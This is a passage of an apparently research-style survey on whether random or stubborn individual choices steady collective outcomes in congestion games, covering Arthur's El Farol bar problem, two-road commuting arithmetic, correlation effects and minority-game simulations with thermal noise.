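# Noise in adaptive route choice: whether random or stubborn individual behaviour improves collective outcomes, from the El Farol bar problem onward

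## The El Farol problem and the meanings of noise

The El Farol problem is a puzzle in game theory about people who all want the same limited resource and must choose without consulting each other. The economist W. Brian Arthur published it in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have since used it as a small model of roads, servers, radio channels and other things that work well until too many people pick them at once. Because people or programs that learn from the same past tend to act alike and overshoot, a little randomness or stubbornness in each individual's choices might leave the whole group better off.

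### Why a shared forecast defeats itself

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go to a bar. They know only how many people came in earlier weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, but if more than 60 do, those who went would rather have stayed at home. Authors differ on whether exactly 60 is too many, but this makes little difference. Recent work keeps the rules almost unchanged. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), for example, gives each visitor a gain when attendance is below the threshold and a loss when the bar is overcrowded.

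Suppose everybody believes a published attendance forecast. If the forecast is above 60, nobody goes, and if it is below 60, all 100 people go. Either way, the forecast is wrong because people believed it. The same thing happens without a published forecast if everyone works out their own by the same method from the same attendance record. Arthur concluded that expectations in such a situation have to differ from person to person, and that the problem has no deductively rational solution. He instead simulated inductive agents, each of which keeps several simple forecasting rules and acts on the one that has lately done best. Average attendance in the simulation settled at about 60.

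Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, agreed with the first half of Arthur's conclusion and disputed the second. The self-defeating argument applies to forecasts of a definite number, but a forecast can also be a probability. Suppose everyone expects each of the others to go with a probability close to 0.6, and a crowded evening is about as bad as an uncrowded one is good. The bar will then be too full roughly half the time, so going and staying home look equally attractive, and a person who goes with that same probability has no reason to do otherwise. Everyone can therefore hold the same forecast and be right.

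It is less clear how a real crowd would settle on going with probability 0.6, since someone who is indifferent between going and staying has no particular reason to choose 0.6 over 0.3. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, add the practical obstacle that even a careful customer who counts the seats in the bar cannot count the people at home who are considering coming.

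### Two roads

The bar is a congestion game, a game in which the payoff of each option depends only on how many players choose it. Commuting is another, with easier arithmetic. Suppose 50 drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each road is 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it. This travel-time rule comes from *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a study of language-model agents, whose choices a large language model produces from a written prompt.

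If 25 drivers take each road, everyone needs 60 minutes. A driver who switched roads alone would be the 26th on the other road and would need 61.6 minutes. This split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing only their own choice. A split of 47 to 3 is far from equilibrium, because the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and any driver who left it would need only 26.4.

There are about 126 trillion ways to choose which 25 drivers take the first road, and every one is an equilibrium. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that a large class of congestion games has equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. *Route vs. Segment*, an economics paper on driving through networks, notes that there are often many such equilibria, and that most require identical people to do different things. The drivers have no way to agree on one. The paper uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's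 word "magic" for what independent drivers would need to approximate an equilibrium anyway.

Drivers don't need to agree if they use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities, here by tossing a fair coin. If all 50 drivers do this, each shares the road with 24.5 others on average and expects to take 60.8 minutes on either road. No driver can reduce their expected time by choosing differently, so universal coin-tossing is also a Nash equilibrium.

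The cost of any split follows from one formula. Let p be the share of drivers on the first road. A fraction p of them needs 20 + 80p minutes and the remaining 1 − p needs 20 + 80(1 − p), so the mean is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − 1/2)².

The average travel time is 60 minutes when drivers split evenly and 100 when they all take one road. The excess over 60 minutes grows with the square of the imbalance, so small imbalances add little. A split of 30 to 20 adds 1.6 minutes, and one of 40 to 10 adds 14.4. If each of N drivers chooses by an independent fair coin flip, the variance of the share on each road is 1/(4N), so the expected excess is 40/N minutes. That is 0.8 minutes for 50 drivers and about a quarter of a second for 10,000, so independent randomness adds almost no delay in a large crowd.

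Averaged over many days, the excess over 60 minutes is 160 times the sum of the share's day-to-day variance and the squared distance of its average from one half. If all 50 drivers take the same road and switch together every morning, the average share on each road is exactly one half, but the variance raises every driver's travel time to 100 minutes a day.

### Correlation

Many agents making the same change at the same time is called synchronisation, and the damage it does has a compact expression. Write A for attendance at the bar, p for the probability that any one person goes, and r for the correlation between the choices of any two people. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances, N of them at p(1 − p) each, plus the covariances of all ordered pairs, N(N − 1) of them at r·p(1 − p) each. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, set this out to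 explain overloads among language-model agents:

Var(A) = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

With 100 people and p = 0.6, independent choices give a variance of 24 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so most weeks bring between 55 and 65 people. If r is 0.1, learning that one person went raises the chance that another went only from 60% to 64%. Yet the bracket grows from 1 to 10.9 and the standard deviation to about 16, so crowds of 45 and 75 become ordinary. At r = 1, either all 100 people go or none do.

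The variance from individual randomness in this formula, p(1 − p), is at most one quarter per person, so it contributes a standard deviation of at most 5 for a crowd of 100. Correlation multiplies this variance by a factor that grows with the crowd. Watching one customer would reveal almost nothing about which regime the bar was in, because a person who goes in 60% of weeks looks the same in both.

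The correlation can also be negative. At r = −1/99 the variance is zero, and exactly 60 people come every week, though not necessarily the same 60. Independent coin-tossing is therefore far better than a synchronised crowd but worse than a well-coordinated one.

This limits what randomness can do. Suppose each person in the crowd with r = 0.1 has a 0.5 chance of ignoring their usual reasoning and instead tossing a private coin that sends them to the bar with probability 0.6. Two people's choices are then correlated only when both use their usual reasoning, so r falls to a quarter of its value, 0.025, and the standard deviation drops from 16 to about 9. More randomness brings it closer to 4.9 but never below. If instead the same 60 regulars come every week and the other 40 never do, the standard deviation is zero, and it rises to about 2 if each person tosses the private coin one week in ten.

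### Kinds of noise

Noise means any random element in how an agent chooses. Authors use the word for mechanisms that enter these formulas at different points, and also for some things that are not random choices.

Random action is the simplest kind of noise: an agent decides what to do and then, with some small probability, does something else. The online textbook Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics, in *Noise and initial conditions*, treats this as error or experimentation and recommends including it in models because a pattern that vanishes under a little noise may not correspond to anything in the real system. Random action weakens correlation directly, but it can also shift the average. Mori and Johnson flip an agent's final decision with probability 0.15 in some of their runs. In a crowd of 100 whose members would otherwise each go with probability 0.6, that flip lowers average attendance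 only from 60 to 57. At a bar with 90 seats, where the right probability is 0.9, the same flip would cut average attendance to 78 and leave 12 seats empty.

Random choice among rules works one step earlier. The agent scores several forecasting rules and picks one at random, favouring those with better scores. A number called the temperature usually sets how random this choice is. At zero the agent always takes the best-scoring rule, and at high values all rules are almost equally likely. If two rules' scores differ by one point, the better rule has a 99% chance of being picked at a temperature of 0.2, 73% at 1 and 55% at 5. Chakraborti and colleagues use the inverse of the temperature, which is infinite for Arthur's agents because they always use their best rule. If both of an agent's rules recommend staying at home, picking between them at random changes nothing. A language model's sampling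 temperature also adds randomness before the final action, by randomising the words the model generates. Mori and Johnson found that decisions varied less with this method than with flipping the final action.

Inertia, the tendency to repeat the previous choice even when another looks better, is the usual form of stubbornness in these models. Suppose 100 drivers are split 60 to 40 between the two roads. If all 60 on the slow road switch, the next day's split is 0 to 100. If each of them switches with probability one sixth, about ten move and the roads balance. But one sixth is right only for that gap. From a split of 52 to 48, the same rule moves nearly nine drivers when only two need to move, and the split ends up alternating between roughly 55 to 45 and 45 to 55. Chakraborti and colleagues, who also call inertia laziness, note more generally that choosing a good switching probability requires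 knowing the number of players, which a decentralised crowd may not know.

Random timing concerns when agents reconsider their choices. Como, Savla and colleagues model drivers who react to what they see on the road as they drive, but respond only occasionally and imperfectly to information about congestion across the whole network. Infrequent reviews alone do not prevent overshooting, because drivers must also review their routes at different times for their errors to cancel. If every driver does so on the first of the month, the crowd overshoots once a month.

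Lasting differences between agents are easy to mistake for noise, although they need not change from week to week. *Information Lags Induce Cycles in Congestion Games* allows for people who switch readily to the emptier option, people who hardly respond, and contrarians who are less likely to leave an option the more crowded it is. Such differences can make total attendance steadier. If half the town goes with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, independently, average attendance is still 60, but the standard deviation is 3.9, compared with 4.9 if everyone goes with probability 0.6. Arthur's agents also had lasting differences. He gave each of them a random handful of forecasting rules at the start, and after that, in his words, "The dynamics in this case are deterministic," so noise in their choices was not what kept attendance near 60.

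Unlike these kinds of noise, outside shocks affect everyone alike. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) models a choice between two options, one of them exposed to rare disasters, and compares the exposed option to a road where an accident or severe weather can cause long delays. The split between the options converges to equilibrium, circles around it or becomes chaotic, depending on how the learners respond to risk. Even a mild shared influence can make attendance vary much more. If the weather moves everyone's probability of going to the bar to 0.7 in half of all weeks and 0.5 in the other half, each person still goes 60% of the time and still tosses a private coin, but the standard deviation of attendance more than doubles, from 4.9 to 11.

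### What a robust outcome could mean

Whether noise makes a crowd more "robust" depends on the measure, and the literature uses at least five. The oldest is whether the average load matches the threshold, which was Arthur's main result. Challet, Marsili and Ottino, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, showed that this is a weak test. If agents draw their forecasting rules uniformly from all possible rules, each one attends with a probability of about 60% without any intelligence, so average attendance comes out right. Mean attendance can still differ from the threshold, as it does in versions of the problem cited in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics* (2023).

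Challet and colleagues argued that the real question is how much attendance fluctuates around capacity, since every empty seat and every person over capacity is waste. Physicists mostly study this in the minority game, a two-option version of the problem in which those on the less crowded side win. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the game in 1997, as Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem*. Its standard measure of these fluctuations is volatility, the variance of the total load divided by the number of agents. Choices are coded as +1 and −1, so the volatility is exactly 1 when agents choose by independent fair coin flips.

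Resistance to selfish deviation is the equilibrium condition again, since a good pattern will not last if individuals gain by leaving it. The table gives these three measures and the mean travel time for four patterns that 50 drivers could fall into on the two roads.

| Pattern | Average share on first road | Standard deviation of its daily count | Mean travel time | Time one driver could save by deviating alone |
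|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 25 on each road every day | 50% | 0 | 60 min | none |
| Everyone tosses a fair coin each day | 50% | 3.5 | 60.8 min | none |
| All 50 change roads together each day | 50% | 25 | 100 min | 78.4 min |
| The same 47 on the first road every day | 94% | 0 | 91 min | 68.8 min |

The third pattern passes on average load and the fourth passes on fluctuations, and both are terrible.

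Fair shares matter more at the bar than on identical roads. Farago, Greenwald and Hall, in *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, score a visit to an uncrowded bar as +1, a visit to a crowded one as −1 and an evening at home as 0. When the same 60 of 100 people go every week, the total score is 60, but the other 40 never go. When everyone goes with probability 0.6, the treatment is equal but the total falls to 0.5, because the crowded weeks nearly cancel the good ones. Going with probability 0.5 is equally fair and gives a total of 47.8, but it is not an equilibrium, because the bar is then almost always uncrowded and each person would do better to go every week. Learning may favour the unfair outcome. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that people who repeat what has worked well for them end up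 either always going or always staying home.

The last meaning is recovery after a change. Farago and colleagues call their randomising learners robust in this sense because attendance followed the bar's capacity when the researchers changed it from 60 to 40 and then to 80. Sixty fixed regulars have no built-in way to adjust. If the bar loses 20 seats, 20 of them have to stop going, and the group must again decide which ones.

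### The claim and how it could fail

This report tests the claim that when many agents learn from the same past, randomness or inertia in their individual choices makes the collective outcome more robust. The variance formula makes this plausible wherever r is positive, but the claim could still be false, or true only in a narrow range.

Noise may not help if the agents are not synchronised to begin with, since it then has nothing to break up and may disturb an arrangement that was working. It might never affect the decision, as when every rule an agent could pick leads to the same choice. It might also be correlated across agents, through a common schedule or signal, and add to the swings. Enough noise to stop the overshooting could pull the average load away from capacity, and enough inertia to steady the crowd could keep it on a closed road. Variety among agents might reduce the swings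 without any randomness, in which case the improvement would be wrongly attributed to noise.

Inertia also creates an incentive problem. When most drivers are slow to switch routes, an alert driver can take the emptier road each morning and arrive early. If enough drivers notice this and become alert too, the traffic loses the inertia that steadied it.

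## Simulations of the El Farol bar

### Arthur's simulation, step by step

Arthur started with several dozen rules for forecasting next week's attendance from past attendance. Some repeat the number from an earlier week, such as last week or five weeks ago. Others average the last four weeks, extend the trend of the last eight, or reflect last week's number around 50, so that 35 becomes 65. One always forecasts 67. Arthur made many copies of each rule and gave each of his 100 agents a random handful, for example 6, 12 or 23 rules.

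Arthur did not spell out how he measured which of an agent's rules had lately been most accurate, but Zambrano obtained the original code and published the formula. Each rule carries an error score U. If the rule forecast s people and y people came, then

new U = λ × old U + (1 − λ) × |s − y|.

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly old mistakes fade. The agent uses the rule with the lowest U.

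Arthur printed a sample record whose last seven weeks are 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Suppose an agent holds these three rules:

| Rule | Error in the week when 22 came | Error in the week when 35 came | Forecast for next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 34 | 13 | 35 |
| Last week reflected around 50 | 22 | 43 | 65 |
| Same as five weeks ago | 12 | 10 | 76 |

The five-week rule made the smallest error both times and now forecasts 76, so the agent stays at home. An agent that lacked this rule and weighted the two weeks equally would rely on "same as last week" and go. Both agents know the same attendance record and act differently only because they hold different rules.

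Nothing is random after the deal, because the rules and the opening attendance figures fix every later week.

Average attendance was 60 in all of Arthur's experiments, whichever types of rule he included and however many he gave the agents. Regular cycles did not last. If several agents expect a crowd because one came three weeks ago, they stay at home and break the pattern. On average, about 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% fewer, although the particular rules kept changing. Arthur compared this to a forest whose outline stays the same while individual trees come and go.

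Arthur explained that forecasting mistakes correct themselves. If 70% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then score well, agents would switch to them, and attendance would rise. He admitted that this argument looked difficult to make exact. It also needs a reasonably varied stock of rules, since if every rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 agents would go every week. He concluded that people who reason inductively, with different and imperfect models, can adapt to one another without ever sharing a correct forecast.

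### Why the average proves little

Challet and colleagues showed that agents need no intelligence to produce an average attendance of 60. Of the 101 possible forecasts, from 0 to 100, 60 are below 60, so an agent following a randomly chosen rule goes to the bar about 59% of the time. By the law of large numbers, average attendance is then close to 60.

This argument requires unbiased rules, meaning that the share of the time they recommend going roughly matches the share of agents the bar can seat. With other rules, average attendance can miss the threshold. Luş, Aydın and colleagues, in *El Farol Revisited*, found that the mean and variance of attendance depend strongly on the threshold. Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar*, gave their agents rules that tend to underestimate attendance. With these rules, attendance could settle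 permanently above the threshold when each agent had few rules and a short memory.

A better test is how far attendance strays from the threshold, with coin-tossing as the benchmark. If 100 people each go with probability 0.6, independently, more than 60 come in 46% of weeks, fewer than 60 in another 46%, and exactly 60 in the remaining 8%. Counting crowded weeks therefore reveals little, because the bar is overcrowded nearly every other week even when nobody overreacts. But the coin-tossers miss the threshold by only 3.9 people on average, and more than 70 come in only about 1.5% of weeks.

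Arthur's agents do much worse than the coin-tossers. Zambrano ran the original code for 10,000 weeks and found a mean attendance of 59.07, a median of exactly 60 and a standard deviation of 12.8, compared with 4.9 for the coin-tossers. Volatility is therefore about 6.6, against 0.96. If attendance roughly follows a bell curve, more than 70 people come nearly one week in five. If all agents go about equally often, the variance formula shows that a correlation of only 0.06 between any two agents' choices would produce swings of this size.

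Attendance appears to have overshot from week to week. It crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 expected if crowded and quiet weeks came in random order, so a quiet week usually followed a crowded one and vice versa. Arthur's varied rules kept average attendance right but did not stop his agents from reacting together.

Zambrano also proved that the long-run distribution of attendance in Arthur's model matches the Nash equilibria of a forecasting game in which people randomise. This explains why the median is 60 and why attendance never settles, but not the size of the swings, because people who randomise independently, as in those equilibria, would produce a standard deviation of at most 5.

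### Better rules, worse results

In the minority game, where the limit is half the crowd, the agents with the best rules can be the ones who lose, as de Cara, Pla and Guinea found in *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model*. In their version, each rule lists a choice for every possible pattern of recent winning sides. With a memory of two rounds there are only four patterns and 16 possible rules, so in a crowd of 1,001 many agents hold each rule.

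If 25 out of 100 people hold the rule that currently leads, all 25 choose the same side. The other 75 behave almost as if they were tossing coins, so about 37 or 38 of them go to each side. The side with the 25 ends up with about 62 people and loses. Because the holders of the leading rule crowd together, all of them lose, while about half of the others win.

The opposite rule gains a point whenever this happens, so it soon catches up. De Cara and colleagues found that lopsided rounds then tend to alternate with nearly even ones. When they gave every agent all 16 rules, about half the rounds looked like the result of coin tosses, and in nearly all the others almost everyone took the same side.

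They also compared random and adaptive behaviour in a single run. For the first 2,048 rounds their agents chose at random but kept scoring their rules, and attendance stayed close to an even split. The large swings appeared as soon as the agents began to act on the scores. Changing the scoring to reward rules more for rounds that ended close to an even split made attendance more dispersed.

Challet and colleagues simulated a bar with 60 seats and also found that adaptive agents could leave more people dissatisfied than random agents did. This happened when the adaptive agents remembered only whether the bar had been crowded in each of the last two weeks and the number of people suited the number of seats. Longer memories improved coordination until the number of histories agents could distinguish reached about a third of the number of agents, which for 100 agents means a memory of about five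 weeks.

More intelligent forecasting changes Arthur's results in Cohen and Restrepo's model, although Arthur wrote that he would be surprised if it did. Each forecasting rule in the model is a random set of weights on past attendance, and in one version agents use whichever of their rules has the smallest squared error. An agent with more rules is likely to have one close to the best possible set of weights, so if everybody has many rules, they all make nearly the same forecast. With more rules, each agent's forecasts fitted past attendance better, but agents made worse use of the bar's seats, and in some runs attendance swung between nobody and everybody.

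Cohen and Restrepo reduced these swings by letting unsuccessful agents redraw their settings at random. An agent whose recent choices were right less than, for example, 70% of the time had a 20% chance each week of drawing a new memory length, a new number of rules and new weights. This brought attendance closer to the threshold, especially where the swings had been large, and the exact percentages mattered little. They credit the variety that redrawing creates. However, all agents in their comparison runs had the same memory length and number of rules, so the runs do not show whether agents who varied from the start would have done as well without continued redrawing.

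### Sticking to a rule

Stubbornness in these models usually means keeping the same rule, not repeating the same action. An agent that predicts attendance by reflecting last week's number around 50 can keep this rule for a year and still switch between going and staying home every week. Arthur's agents already have some of this stubbornness, because they drop a rule that has worked only after it has failed repeatedly. A λ close to 1 in the scoring formula makes agents more loyal to their rules.

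Atilgan and Atilgan, in *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol*, compared three ways for agents to change rules. In the simplest, an agent keeps its rule as long as it works and replaces it with a random one as soon as it fails. In the second, the agent looks at the rules that would have been right last week and moves to the one with the closest forecast. In the third, it moves to the rule with the most past successes.

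With short memories, average attendance was near 50 under all three methods. As memory grew, attendance rose to the threshold when agents replaced failed rules at random, but levelled off below it when they chose rules on merit. Agents who counted past successes also became more alike. About 90% of the rules they used repeated an earlier week's attendance, although such rules made up only about a quarter of the pool.

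This is evidence that replacing rules at random can work better than keeping those that have succeeded before, but only for average attendance. Atilgan and Atilgan made every rule available to every agent, knowing this would produce the largest fluctuations, and they mostly reported mean attendance. They also suggested, but did not simulate, a version closer to ordinary stubbornness, in which an agent gives up a rule only after several failures in a row.

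### Private and shared changes in taste

People can also differ in what they want. In *Adapting to heterogeneous comfort levels*, De Sanctis and Galla kept the method of choosing unchanged and varied the comfort level, the attendance above which a person would rather not be there. Each agent has two fixed rules and always uses the one with the higher score. In each round, all agents see the same randomly drawn signal instead of the attendance record, and each rule gives a choice for every signal. A rule's score then rises or falls by the difference between attendance and the agent's comfort level.

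Attendance swings widely when all agents have the same comfort level, there are more than about three agents per possible signal, and the agents start with no preference between their rules. The large swings disappeared when De Sanctis and Galla gave half of the agents a slightly higher comfort level and the other half a slightly lower one. In the smallest case they simulated, with 300 agents, a difference of less than one-fifth of a person between the two levels was enough.

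Such a small difference in taste matters because scores accumulate. If an agent likes a slightly fuller bar, whichever of its rules recommends going more often gains a small scoring advantage round after round. Over tens of thousands of rounds, the advantage grows until the agent stops switching rules. With one possible signal for every five agents, these differences led more than 80% of agents to settle permanently on one rule.

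Large swings remained when the agents' rules leaned towards going by different amounts but their comfort levels were the same. When the rules' overall lean did not match the crowd's average comfort level, a crowd with varied comfort levels missed the right average attendance, while a uniform crowd could still reach it if the mismatch was small and there were few signals.

De Sanctis and Galla then made comfort levels change over time, which directly tests whether noise has to be independent. In every round, a coin flip moved each comfort level up or down by a fixed amount. In some runs a single flip applied to everyone, and in others each agent had a private flip. Any one agent's comfort level behaves the same way in both cases, and only whether the agents' changes coincide differs.

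Shared flips did not noticeably change how widely attendance swung, compared with a comfort level fixed at its average. Private flips reduced the swings considerably when there were few signals or a moderate number, but made no difference when there were many. They also seemed to reduce the swings more than equally large permanent differences in comfort level. This comparison is less certain because the runs with private flips took a long time to settle, and the mathematical theory supporting the results for fixed comfort levels does not cover changing ones.

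The contrast comes from how agents score their rules. If everyone has the same comfort level, all agents use the same number for scoring, the gap between attendance and that level. A shared flip changes this number in the same way for everyone. Private flips give agents different numbers, so two agents with the same pair of rules no longer have to switch between them in the same round.

The noise in this experiment affects only how agents judge their rules, and shared noise neither helped nor hurt. The shared weather in the earlier example acted directly on people's choices and widened the swings.

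### Regulars and outsiders

Whitehead replaced forecasting with habit, using a learning model that Ido Erev and Alvin Roth published in 1998. Each person has an urn of green and red balls and draws one every week, going to the bar if it is green and staying at home if it is red. The person then puts the ball back and adds more of the same colour, with more balls for a better evening. They add the most after an uncrowded bar, fewer after an evening at home, and fewest, but still some, after a crowded bar.

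Suppose an uncrowded evening at the bar adds three balls to a person's urn, an evening at home adds two, and a crowded evening at the bar adds one. Everyone starts with six green balls and four red, and so goes with probability 60%. After one uncrowded evening at the bar, a person's probability of going rises to 69%, and after one evening at home it falls to 50%. A single random draw can therefore give two people who started with identical urns different probabilities of going. Later draws change the probabilities less, because the urn holds more balls.

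The drift reinforces itself. Once the regulars nearly fill the bar, they find just enough room, while an occasional visitor often makes it too crowded and has a bad evening. Regulars therefore come more often and occasional visitors less. Whitehead proved that, with probability one, the drift ends in a Nash equilibrium where some people always go and the rest always stay home. This is a theorem, not a simulation result, but its agents are hypothetical, as Arthur's are. It describes the long run and doesn't establish how many weeks the sorting takes.

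Attendance then stops swinging, but about 40 people never go to the bar. They had the same tastes and started with the same urn as everyone else, and their early draws happened to go against them. The randomness determines who attends and then fades, so it does not keep the crowd flexible.

Someone who has had 1,000 good evenings in a row has 3,006 green balls and four red ones, and stays home about once in 14 years. If the bar lost 20 seats, this person would keep coming, and each crowded evening would add another green ball.

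### What invented agents can show

A single simulation run can prove that something is possible. Arthur's run shows that a crowd can keep its average attendance near 60 without communication and without randomness after the initial assignment of predictors. Researchers can also change one detail of a simulation and hold everything else fixed, as De Sanctis and Galla did when they replaced a shared coin with private ones. It would be very hard to do the same to the tastes of a real crowd.

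A weakness of these simulations is that their results depend on details the modeller chooses. In Cohen and Restrepo's runs, the same bar settles above its threshold, hovers around it or swings between empty and full, depending on how much agents remember, how many rules they hold and how they score them. Nobody derived those settings from watching customers. The agents' goal is also an assumption. Arthur's agents try to forecast attendance accurately rather than to have good evenings. In the version that comes with NetLogo, a programming environment for such simulations, a perfectly rational agent would go every week, because the model has no penalty for visiting a crowded bar. Challet and colleagues judge a rule by the decision it leads to, so if the threshold is 60 and 59 people come, a forecast of 5 scores better than a forecast of 61.

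A realistic average attendance does not show that a model has the right mechanism. It is about 60 for coin-tossers, Arthur's forecasters and Whitehead's regulars, but the standard deviations are 4.9, 12.8 and zero respectively. Telling which of them real people resemble would require the attendance figure for every week and, ideally, a list of who came.

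## Simulations of the minority game

The El Farol simulations are hard to compare because each modeller chose a different set of forecasting rules. In the minority game, agents predict only which of two sides will be less crowded, and they draw their rules at random from a complete list. With fewer modelling choices to make, physicists could vary one parameter at a time. Between 1999 and 2002 they worked out when random choice makes crowd sizes steadier and when it has no effect, after a public argument about how long a simulation has to run.

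### One round with five agents

Yeung and Zhang (2008) give the standard definition of the game in *Minority Games*. In each round, an odd number N of agents simultaneously choose one of two sides. Because N is odd, one side is always less crowded, and the agents on that side win. Everyone then learns which side won. The public history is the list of the last m winning sides, so there are 2^m possible histories.

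As in the version by de Cara and colleagues, a rule is a lookup table that lists which side to choose after each possible history. Physicists call such a table a strategy. There are 16 possible tables with a memory of two and more than four billion with a memory of five, but many are nearly alike. Yeung and Zhang note that simulations give almost the same results with only 2^(m+1) tables, where m is the memory, chosen so that any two disagree on either half of the histories or all of them.

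Before the first round, each agent draws a few tables, usually two, at random and keeps them for the whole game. Every table starts with a score of zero. After each round, a table gains a point if its entry for that round matched the winning side and loses a point otherwise, whether or not the agent used it. The agent always follows its highest-scoring table and breaks ties at random.

Suppose five agents with a memory of two rounds have played six rounds, and the last two winning sides were left and then right. Each agent looks up the line for "left, right" in both of its tables.

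| Agent | First table | Second table | Agent goes | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | score 2, names left | score 0, names right | left | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | score 4, names left | score −2, names left | left | 3 and −3 |
| 3 | score 0, names right | score 2, names left | left | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | score 2, names right | score −2, names left | right | 3 and −3 |
| 5 | score 0, names right | score −4, names right | right | 1 and −3 |

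Three agents go left and two go right, so right wins. If left counts as −1 and right as +1, the total is −1, the smallest imbalance five agents can produce. Agent 2 would have lost with either table, since both gave left. Agents 1 and 3 followed their better table and lost. Each now has two tied tables and will toss a coin to choose between them. The history becomes "right, right", so the next round uses a different line of every table.

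Agents make a small mistake by scoring their unused tables as if their own choice did not affect the result. Agent 1's second table gains a point for naming the right-hand side, but if Agent 1 had gone there, that side would have had three people and lost.

### Histories per agent

The collective result depends mainly on the number of possible histories per agent. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo gave 101 agents two strategy tables each and ran the game 32 times for every memory length. With short memories, the number of agents on each side fluctuated much more than if they had chosen by coin toss, and the size of the fluctuations varied widely between runs. The fluctuations shrank as memory grew, and were below the coin-toss level at a memory of five and smallest at six. With longer memories, they slowly returned to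 the coin-toss level.

Savit and colleagues then varied the crowd from 11 to 1,001 agents and found that volatility depends almost entirely on the ratio α = 2^m/N, where m is the number of past rounds each agent remembers and N is the number of agents. Volatility is lowest at a critical value of α, which later calculations put at 0.3374 for agents with two strategy tables. For 101 agents, α is 0.32 at a memory of five rounds and 0.63 at six. Agents in a crowd of 10,000 would need to remember about 12 rounds to reach the critical value, and agents in a crowd of a million about 18.

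Below the critical ratio, doubling the number of agents without lengthening their memory doubles the volatility, whereas the volatility of agents who choose by coin toss stays at 1.

The improvement near the critical ratio is large. Coolen's *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games* derives equations for how consistently agents stick to one table in a closely related version of the game. Putting the solution into a volatility formula from Marsili and Challet's *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* gives a volatility of about 0.11 at the critical ratio for a very large crowd. With 10,000 agents, the number on each side then has a standard deviation of 17, compared with 50 for coin-tossers. By the variance formula for the bar, a volatility below 1 means the average correlation between two agents' choices is slightly negative. Coolen's equations also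 imply that about two-thirds of the agents at this point are "frozen", meaning they end up using the same table every round.

Savit and colleagues explain the large swings at low ratios by following one history, say "left, right", each time it appears. The first time, the agents split about evenly. Suppose right wins narrowly. Every table that prescribes right after this history gains a point, so an agent whose tables were otherwise tied now prefers one that prescribes right. Only agents whose two tables both prescribe left still go left. Each table prescribes left with probability one half, so these agents make up a quarter of the total, and the other three-quarters go right and lose. The tables that prescribe left then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the agents split nearly evenly again the third time the history appears.

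When memory was short, Savit and colleagues found this alternation for every history. De Cara and colleagues saw the same pattern of even and lopsided rounds in their version of the bar. With 101 agents and a memory of four rounds, each side won half the time after every possible sequence of four winners, so no agent did better than 50%. Sequences of five winners did contain some information about the next winner, but the agents could not remember that far back. With memories of six or more, some agents won more than half their rounds.

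In 1999 the physicist Andrea Cavagna replaced the record of past winners with a random string shown to every agent, and volatility hardly changed, although Yeung and Zhang note a small difference above the critical ratio. The agents synchronise because they all respond to the same signal and keep score in the same way, so the signal need not be the true history. Many later simulations therefore use random signals, and the number of possible signals replaces 2^m in the ratio.

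### Temperature

Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999), in *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, let agents sometimes use the rule that is behind. In their thermal minority game, an agent uses rule a with probability

exp(P_a / T) / [sum over all the agent's rules b of exp(P_b / T)],

where P_a is the rule's score and T is the temperature. With two rules, only the gap between the scores matters, and T = 0 gives the original game. The noise has no effect when an agent's two rules agree, which two randomly drawn tables do for half of all histories on average.

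Cavagna and colleagues also replaced the choice between two sides with bids of any size, positive or negative. The signal in each round is a random direction in a space with D dimensions, a rule is a fixed direction in the same space, and the bid depends on how closely the two line up. A rule loses points if its bid has the same sign as the total bid and gains points if the signs are opposite, in proportion to the size of both. D/N replaces α, and at zero temperature the volatility curve has the same shape as in the original game. Most runs used 100 agents with two rules each. Cavagna and colleagues let 10,000 rounds pass, measured the next 10,000, and averaged over 100 random assignments of the rules.

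At a ratio of 0.1, agents who always use their best rule do worse than coin-tossers. Raising the temperature reduced the volatility to below the coin-flip level. It stayed there while the temperature rose by a factor of more than 100, then climbed back to the coin-flip level. At a ratio of 0.25, which is below critical but where agents already do better than coin-tossers, a similar range of temperatures reduced the volatility further.

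Above the critical ratio of signals to agents, temperatures below about 1 made little difference to the volatility, and higher ones increased it. Cavagna and colleagues wrote that "almost every kind of individual stochasticity of the agents improves the global behaviour", but this is true only below that ratio.

As the bar example showed, private coin tosses alone could not have reduced the volatility below 1, so the random choice of rules must have done more than weaken the correlation between agents.

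### The argument over short runs

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina (2000), in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market*, objected that temperature only changes the speed of the game. Agents have to see signals from about D different directions before their scores mean much, so the game evolves over periods proportional to D. Challet and colleagues argued that each agent's random choices average out over such a period, leaving an equation in which T appears only as a factor of 1/T multiplying the rate at which the agents' probabilities change. If that is right, a crowd at T = 20 follows the same path as one at T = 10 but takes twice as long, and both end with the same volatility.

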